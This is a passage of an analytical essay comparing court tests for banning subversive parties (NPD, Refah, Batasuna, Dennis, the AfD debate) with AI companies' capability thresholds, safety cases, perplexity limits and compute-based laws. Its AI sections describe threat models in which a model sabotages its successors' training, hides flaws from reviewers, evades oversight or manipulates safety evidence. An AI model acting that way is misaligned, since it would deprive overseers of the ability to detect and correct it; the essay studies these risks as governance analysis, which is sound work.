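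The court also said that a party will normally meet the test if it uses force to pursue its aims, or if it creates an "atmosphere of fear" in a limited area that is objectively likely to keep people out of politics. This part of the test makes more sense as a response to harm than as a forecast of success. A small violent group may have no chance of overthrowing the state, but people who are afraid to vote or stand for office have already lost some of their democratic rights.

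Unlike the argument from proportionality, the German test is all or nothing. The judges held that Article 21(2) leaves no room for a separate test of proportionality, so the court must ban any party that meets the conditions, and at the time it could not impose a milder penalty. Later in 2017, parliament amended the Basic Law to let the court exclude parties with anti-constitutional aims from state funding, whether or not they have any potential to succeed. In January 2024 the court used this power to cut off funding for six years to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat. German law now applies something close to the aims rule when deciding whether to cut a party's funding, and something close to the prospect rule when deciding whether to ban it.

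### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a national ban on a political party violates the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows limits on freedom of association only if they are "necessary in a democratic society".

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on the subject is *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah was an Islamist party that won about 22% of the vote in Turkey's 1995 general election, more than any other party, and led a coalition government for a year. A January 1997 opinion poll projected that it would win 38% of the vote if an election were held immediately and 67% at the next general election. Quimbee's case brief for law students, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, also mentions the 67% figure. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved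 the party. Its leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious groups, some had called for Islamic law, and some had left open the use of force.

According to a case summary on the legal research site Lexploria, the Strasbourg judges considered whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", whether the leaders' words and acts were attributable to the whole party, and whether those words and acts added up to a clear picture of an undemocratic society. On imminence, they relied on Refah's election results, which showed that the party had a real potential to take power "without being restricted by the compromises inherent in a coalition".

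That reasoning depends on Refah losing a check on its power. When it governed, its coalition partner could block its plans, but the judges thought it might soon govern alone. The 1995 election result and Refah's rise in the polls were solid evidence for this, but the projection of an election four years away was weak evidence. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* records that three of the seven judges who first heard the case thought the ban disproportionate, while all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber upheld it on review.

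In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), the court upheld a ban on a party that had no comparable path to power. Batasuna wanted an independent Basque state, and its electoral alliance won about 10% of the vote in the Basque region's 2001 election. Spain's Supreme Court dissolved it in 2003 because of its links to ETA, an armed group that killed more than 800 people over several decades. The evidence included the party's refusal to condemn ETA's attacks and its use of convicted ETA members as candidates or officials. The European court unanimously found that Spain had good reason to ban the party.

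In the NPD case, the German judges read this decision as proof that the European Court of Human Rights does not always require a party to have a serious chance of success before it can be banned. They noted that the court had treated approval of terrorism as sufficient grounds, without relying on the party's size or its threat to the constitution. In several other cases, the European court had ruled against bans in Turkey and Bulgaria, partly because the parties had no real chance of changing anything. These decisions suggest that weakness helps protect a party from a ban if it behaves peacefully, but not if it supports terrorism.

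The German and European tests may still conflict, since a danger can be possible without being "sufficiently imminent". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court argued that they are compatible, because the Strasbourg court accepts preventive bans, gives states some freedom over timing, and considers national history. Some legal scholars disagree and think the German test requires too little danger. No one has had to settle the question, because Germany has not banned a party since the KPD in 1956. The KPD complained to Strasbourg in 1957, but the commission that then screened complaints rejected its case without considering how imminent the danger was. It reasoned that the Convention does not protect efforts to destroy the rights it guarantees.

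### Dennis and Brandenburg

The United States has no equivalent of Article 21(2), so its courts have mostly dealt with subversive parties in criminal cases about speech. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that did so. Prosecutors had charged them with conspiring to form a party that would teach and advocate a revolution, not with attempting one.

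The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's lead opinion adopted a formula from Learned Hand, the judge who had written the appeals court's decision. Under it, courts ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. This is nearly the expected-loss rule, which Hand had proposed in algebraic form four years earlier in a case about a barge that broke loose.

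Vinson expressly rejected the argument that the probability of success should decide the case. In his view, the government did not have to wait until a coup was about to begin, and even an attempt that was doomed from the start could do enough damage to justify preventing it. He pointed to the party's strict discipline and the state of the Cold War, but did not estimate its chances of success. When the evil is as grave as the violent overthrow of the government, a court that doesn't estimate how improbable it is can uphold almost any conviction.

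Justice William Douglas objected to this in dissent. He thought the Communists' strength within the United States was the main issue and that the trial had produced no evidence about it. He called them "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and believed their party had little following. Douglas was in effect asking for the kind of evidence the German judges examined in the NPD case 66 years later.

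*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) replaced this approach with a much stricter one. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to film a small rally on an Ohio farm. Hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross, and Brandenburg said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

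The court did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but the 1949 convictions would probably fail the newer test, since nobody expected the Communists' teaching to produce an uprising within days. The *Brandenburg* test suits a speaker in front of an angry crowd, but it would be bad at detecting a movement that spends ten years preparing to take power, because such a movement might never give a speech that makes lawbreaking imminent. American law relies on other checks against such a movement, including prosecutions for conspiring to use force.

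The decisions line up as follows:

| Case | Strength of the group | Prospect of success required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dennis* (1951) | Tens of thousands of members, few voters | None fixed; judges weigh it against the gravity of the harm | Convictions upheld |
| KPD (1956) | 2.2% of the national vote | None | Banned |
| *Brandenburg* (1969) | A small rally | Likely and imminent lawbreaking | Conviction reversed |
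| *Refah* (2003) | About 22% of the national vote, and rising | "Sufficiently imminent" risk to democracy | Ban upheld |
| *Batasuna* (2009) | About 10% of the Basque vote | None evident, given its links to terrorism | Ban upheld |
| NPD (2017) | 1.3% of the national vote | At least possible | Not banned |

### Too weak to ban, or too strong

Critics of the potentiality test say it creates a dilemma. The court may not ban a party while it is weak, but once the party is strong enough to be dangerous, a ban would deprive millions of people of the party they voted for, and they may turn to something worse. A strong party might also win enough power to block any application for a ban. In Germany, for example, it could join the federal government and vote against an application in both chambers.

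The first half of the dilemma is less serious than it seems, because leaving a party with no prospects alone does little harm, and the police can still deal with its crimes. The test fails only if a party can go from hopeless to unstoppable before anyone manages to ban it. Setting a safety margin for a fast-growing capability is the same problem, because both depend on how fast the threat grows and how fast the authorities can act.

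A party can grow faster than a court can decide whether to ban it. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% to 18.3% in 28 months, while Germany's Constitutional Court took 37 months to decide the second NPD case and almost five years to decide the KPD's, though it banned the Socialist Reich Party within a year. But the judges would probably not have had to wait for the Nazis' breakthrough in 1930, because they would also have considered the party's violence and growing membership. That is a good reason to consider several kinds of evidence instead of setting a minimum share of the vote.

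Defenders of party bans argue that a large vote is no legal defence, because a constitution that protects basic rights from majorities can't stop protecting them when the party attacking them becomes popular. They are right about the law, but this does not show that a ban would work. The other option is to use milder measures earlier. Under German law, the court can cut a party's funding while the party is still weak, or ban only one part of it, such as a state branch, if that part is sufficiently independent.

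### The debate over the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is now on the strong side of the dilemma. Founded in 2013, it came second in the 2025 federal election with 20.8% of the vote, and in September 2026 it won 43.8% in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. On 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier, the first from a far-right party to lead a German state since the Second World War, as Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports. Siegmund received 44 of 83 votes although the AfD holds 39 seats, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him in the secret ballot. His government will need votes from outside the party to pass laws, the sort of check that the Strasbourg judges feared Refah would escape.

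On the same day, ten of the sixteen states called for a review of whether a ban could succeed. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* describes their plan for a working group of the federal and state governments, which would collect evidence and report by November 2027. The group would also consider milder steps, such as excluding the party from state funding. The ten states have a clear majority in the Bundesrat, which is due to take up the proposal on 18 December.

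Hardly anyone disputes that the AfD has the potential the NPD lacked. *Rückt ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren näher?* (Knauth, 2026) says the party is certainly big enough to meet that part of the 2017 test, so the legal argument is mostly about its aims and whether it is working systematically to achieve them. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation, citing an attitude to ethnicity that disregards human dignity. The AfD sued, and in February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted its request for interim relief. *Verfassungsschutz legt Begründung für AfD-Einstufung vor* (Jüdische Allgemeine, 2026) reports that the agency has now submitted its reasons. Hearings in the main case should begin in March 2027. The case has no formal bearing on a ban, but ban proceedings would involve much of the same evidence.

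Politicians are divided, even within the same party. Peter Tschentscher, the Social Democratic mayor of Hamburg, which started the initiative, sees numerous signs that the AfD is unconstitutional. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, expects an application to fail. Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, supports the review but told reporters that a ban cannot be the answer to the election of an AfD premier. Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, warned that a well-meant attempt could have the opposite effect. Chancellor Friedrich Merz also has reservations, and eight academics have called the idea a mistake, according to iefimerida's *Γερμανία* (2026), a Greek news report. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

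Timing will be a problem even if the working group recommends a ban. If the Bundesrat applied as soon as the group reported, and the court took as long as it did over the NPD, it would rule around the end of 2030, after the next federal election, due in 2029. At the pace of the 1952 case against the Socialist Reich Party, the court would rule in late 2028, but the AfD is far larger than that party was and the evidence would take longer to hear. The intelligence agencies would also have to withdraw any informants from the party's leadership before the proceedings, or risk the case failing as the first NPD case did in 2003.

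### Whether bans have prevented anything

A judgment records what the judges believed would happen without a ban, but it can't show whether they were right. The data that political scientists have collected can't show this either. Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa's *Mapping 'Militant Democracy'* (2017) traced party bans in European democracies from 1945 to 2015. It found several dozen, a large share of them in Turkey, with targets that included neo-Nazis, communists, separatists and Islamists. Bans are therefore more common than Germany's two cases suggest. Botelho and Garoupa's data cover the rules countries adopt, not their effects.

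Comparing countries that ban parties with countries that do not would be misleading, because governments tend to ban parties where they already feel threatened. If democracy is weaker in the countries with bans, the bans may have failed, or the danger may have been greater to begin with. Bans are also too few, and their circumstances too varied, for statistics to separate these explanations with much confidence.

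West German communists founded a new party, the DKP, in 1968, and the government let it operate. It never won more than about 0.3% of the vote in a federal election. This suggests that the ban on the KPD was preventing very little by then, although the new party might have done better in the poorer and less settled country of the early 1950s.

In Turkey, members of the dissolved Refah regrouped in the Virtue Party, which won about 15% of the vote in 1999. The Constitutional Court banned Virtue in 2001, and some of its members then founded the Justice and Development Party under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been Refah's mayor of Istanbul. The new party won 34% of the vote and almost two-thirds of the seats in November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber upheld the ban on Refah. It had dropped much of Refah's programme, so the bans may have made political Islam more moderate, but they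 may equally have done little more than delay its rise to power by a few years.

The Basque case offers perhaps the strongest support for bans. ETA ended its armed campaign in 2011, and the following year Spain's Constitutional Court allowed Batasuna's former supporters to take part in politics through a new party, Sortu, whose statutes reject violence. The ban on Batasuna had given them a strong reason to break with ETA, since they could not otherwise return to elections. But Spanish and French police were arresting ETA's leaders throughout those years, and public support for the group had been falling, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the ban.

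A decision not to ban a party is easier to check than a ban, because the party goes on competing and a mistaken refusal becomes obvious once it takes power. The NPD won 0.4% of the vote in the federal election eight months after the court's ruling and has remained marginal since, so the judges' forecast has held up well. If they had banned the party, its collapse would have looked like the result of the ban, so even an unnecessary ban can seem successful.

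## The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The companies that build AI systems make most of the decisions about when to restrict them, and there is no equivalent of Germany's Constitutional Court. They make these decisions under safety policies they wrote themselves. Each policy lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do once a model has them. The policies set a lower threshold for taking subversion seriously than the German potentiality test does, but reaching it usually leads only to more analysis.

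### Plausible, or impossible to rule out

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a threshold for misaligned systems, meaning those with aims their developers did not intend. A system crosses it if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it "plausible" that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI that works inside AI companies, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

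This threshold covers capability and opportunity but not propensity. It concerns what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", whether or not it tends to pursue that goal. Because the threshold depends partly on access, Anthropic could in principle bring a system back below it by reducing the system's access.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the model's surroundings. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

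Neither company gives a probability for its wording. "Plausible" might mean one chance in a hundred, and a cautious person might be unable to rule out something with a one in ten thousand chance. The burden of proof matters more than the exact probability. In the NPD case, the Bundesrat had to produce evidence that the party might succeed, and its application failed because it couldn't do so. At Google, missing evidence counts against the model, because a company that has tested a capable model badly can't rule much out.

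OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is harder to compare. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is "High" in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework sets no threshold for undermining safeguards, which it mentions only as a subject for research, so it deals with subversion mostly by tracking the hacking and self-improvement abilities that might make it possible.

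In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes loss of control among its risk tiers and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

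OpenAI has also used Google's phrase. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the day before. It has since released several Astra models, so the finding did not lead to a lasting ban.

### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

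The consequences range from a written assessment to a halt in development:

| Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: plausible sabotage | An account of the system's abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in a report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Regular assessments of the risk that remains, and more safeguards if it is unacceptable | An internal "governance function" |
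| Google: acceleration or automation of AI research | A safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use, and stronger security | An internal "governance function" |
| OpenAI: High | Safeguards before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI: Critical | Safeguards during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

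Google requires these assessments before it releases a model or uses it internally for sensitive work, such as building security systems. It does not require them before further development, so it can keep training a model while deciding whether that model is safe to use. Google does not consider a model's propensities when deciding whether to investigate it, but it may accept a model that has reached the stealth threshold if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the dangerous propensities.

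Each company judges its own product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve a decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems create much the same danger anyway.

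Outside reviewers have some influence at Anthropic because they can embarrass the company, but they can't stop it. Anthropic must get an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

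A policy can also be vague about how well safeguards must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned systems inside the company. But the reviewer found almost nothing in it about how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

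A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as completing hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, while a risk threshold is a level of expected harm. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can restrict different models. Suppose one model can complete 40-hour hacking tasks but runs on a sealed machine, so its chance of causing a disaster is one in 100,000. A second model can complete only 10-hour tasks but has open internet access, and its chance is one in 1,000. A capability threshold of 20 hours would restrict only the first model, while a risk threshold of one in 10,000 would restrict only the second.

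The risk threshold is clearly better in this example, because harm is what people want to prevent. It accounts for safeguards and propensity, and it gives companies a reason to improve their checks. But the example supplies probabilities that companies would have to estimate in practice. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on well-understood physics and many thousands of combined years of reactor operation, while nobody has comparable evidence for an AI system that might sabotage its successor. The people making the estimate also usually work for the company that wants to release the model. A capability threshold leaves less room for wishful thinking because it depends on whether a model completes the tasks, although testers can still miss some of its ability.

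All three companies use capability to decide when to investigate and risk to decide whether to proceed. Google sets its most serious thresholds by tracing the main routes to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Once a model has those abilities, Google estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. This is a sensible way to treat a capable but well-contained coding agent, because its ability triggers an investigation and its containment counts as evidence that the company can keep using it.

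The second step is the weak point. Google requires residual risk to be "acceptable" without saying how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This amounts to the expected-loss rule without numbers, and the company applying it earns much of the benefit.

Comparisons with rivals can loosen the standard further. When Google assesses the risk that people will misuse a model, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, releasing one more may add little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising even if no company makes a decision it considers unacceptable. Anthropic says it will disclose significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

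### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires a safety case for its most serious thresholds, OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that serves the same purpose.

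If a company wants a coding agent to work on the software that trains its next model, its main claim would be that the agent will not plant a lasting flaw in that model. While the agent is weak, the company can argue that it lacks the skill to do so, citing tests in which reviewers found every flaw the agent tried to hide. Once the agent can fool a reviewer, the company has to rely on other checks, such as automated monitoring and limits on which files the agent can change. It can also offer evidence that the agent has no tendency to deceive people. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge whichever one looks weakest.

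Anthropic expects the same progression. Its policy allows a fairly simple case based on limited capability when sabotage first becomes plausible. Later, Anthropic expects the case to combine restricted access, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensity for sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because of their limited capabilities, a reason that weakens as models improve.

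Showing that reviewers rarely miss flaws can take a lot of testing. If they catch all of 300 hidden flaws, the company can be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 1% of similar ones. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require them to catch all of about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to flaws like those in the tests, and only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

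If a company uses AI to write its safety case, a system that can subvert oversight might be able to subvert the safety case too, since the safety case is one of the checks on the system. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments while being good at manipulating evidence. Its policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, including an analysis of whether the key evidence is suspect.

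### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists separately what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

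The company's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Google similarly says that some of its own safeguards have much less social value if other companies don't adopt them.

Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the figure falls to about 3.0%, so pausing alone still helps. It makes things worse only if it raises the risk from each of the other three above about 1.33%, perhaps because they relax or because they lose the benefit of the fourth company's research. Anthropic therefore has to show that its rivals would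 become considerably more dangerous, not just that they would carry on. Its policy offers no evidence of this, and Anthropic concedes there that the situation "has not yet arisen".

*Time* reported the change as the end of the company's main safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that, without fixed thresholds that could force a halt, the danger might grow gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. I think this is the most serious drawback of the change.

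Outsiders can hold a company to a promise to stop at a certain point much more easily than to a promise to weigh risks and benefits, because they can check whether it stopped.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in a close race where some competitors cannot make such an argument. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic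 may still choose to pause.

Anthropic had already loosened its safety margin in 2024. Its first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the models the company tested and the danger level. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that three months was too short for thorough work. These complaints about testing are reasonable, but greater uncertainty about the danger level is normally a reason for a larger margin.

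### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for automated research matters because faster research leaves people less time to respond, so every other threshold needs a larger safety margin. It does not measure subversion directly.

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

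Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. Version 3.4 also made clear that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much.

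On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. That comes close to meeting the threshold on observed progress too. But well-specified tasks are easier to automate than most work, and the policy refers to capabilities overall, so the two findings are compatible. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted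 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Acting on expected progress builds in a safety margin. Measuring a rate of progress takes months, and by the time a doubling is obvious, several stronger models may exist. Google's equivalent threshold applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, so it will tend to apply later, though Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its most serious levels. But expectations are harder to check than measured progress. Anthropic announced this expectation to potential investors, who may see faster progress as a reason to buy shares as well as a risk.

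A false alarm would have fairly minor consequences, because meeting the threshold mostly commits Anthropic to stronger security research, fuller records of its internal AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and external review. Meeting it probably doesn't trigger either promise to delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best public model, so Anthropic can hardly claim that no competitor is close. It is also unclear which models now count as "highly capable", because a company's rate of progress isn't a property of any one model.

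### Limits on AI that is already aligned

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

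The limits would apply even to AI with no hostile aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's warning that, even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is the opposite of the aims rule and conflicts with Huang and colleagues' formula, in which a motive score of zero makes the whole risk zero.

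One argument for OpenAI's position is that nobody can confirm that a system is perfectly aligned if its reasoning is too complicated for people to follow. The system's motive score might be zero, but nobody would be justified in assuming so. This argument is compatible with the realistic-prospect condition, since there is still a chance that the system will subvert its oversight.

The other argument applies even if the alignment is perfect. People who can't understand a system's decisions may approve them all, until their approval no longer makes any difference. They would then have lost control without the system subverting any check, so the realistic-prospect condition gives no reason to prevent it. Anyone who wants a limit for this reason needs a separate principle about how much people should decide for themselves.

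### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a measure that different companies can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

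log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and expects today's main methods of checking their alignment to get worse. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Meeting that condition could mean developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A capability threshold would therefore trigger the restriction, but better oversight could lift it, much as better oversight raises the danger level under the prospect rule.

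Models may pass through that range quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop of 0.02 takes eleven months at the older rate and about seven weeks at the newer one. The data cover 13 models and the test text is OpenAI's own code, so the exact rates may not hold for other kinds of text.

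Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He called pretraining loss, which is equivalent to log-perplexity, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

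The evidence for the first of these complaints is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so perplexity missed a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

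Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, though this problem is easier to fix. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of words would give both models the same score.

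Gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. They prefer other ways of slowing development, but still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it involves a concrete number.

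A limit on finished models would also let research continue. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep finding better algorithms during the limit, and could then advance very quickly once it was lifted or somebody stole the results. He prefers caps on computing power. Such caps become less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, whereas perplexity does reflect that kind of progress when it happens in pretraining.

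Stein-Perlman's other objection is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Companies can measure perplexity precisely, but they have no comparable measure of whether people can still monitor a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a first step toward one by proposing to track how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. It also proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself and how companies divide their computing power, and having outside evaluators inside the company verify the figures.

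## Legal triggers for restricting AI systems

Companies can't rewrite laws when they become inconvenient, as they can with their own safety policies. Legislators in the EU and the United States have tied their rules to the computing power used to build a model, the harm it might cause, or how people use it. Most of these rules require developers to test their models and publish information. Few let a government stop a particular model, though the US government did so in effect in June 2026 by using export controls.

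### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model trained with fewer operations if it is capable enough.

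California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses to modify it later. Developers must publish a report on each model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Crossing either threshold mostly creates paperwork and does not block a release. Other laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, lists four recurring measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk.

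Legislators like to use training compute as a trigger because a developer knows how much a model will take before training ends, and an inspector can check the amount against electricity bills and cloud invoices. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations keeps 100,000 chips busy for about a month. A company is very unlikely to do that by accident.

Compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high, so compute is easy to verify only with access to the developer's records.

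backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, some models at or near the frontier seem to fall below California's line, in which case Anthropic would not owe the state a release report on them.

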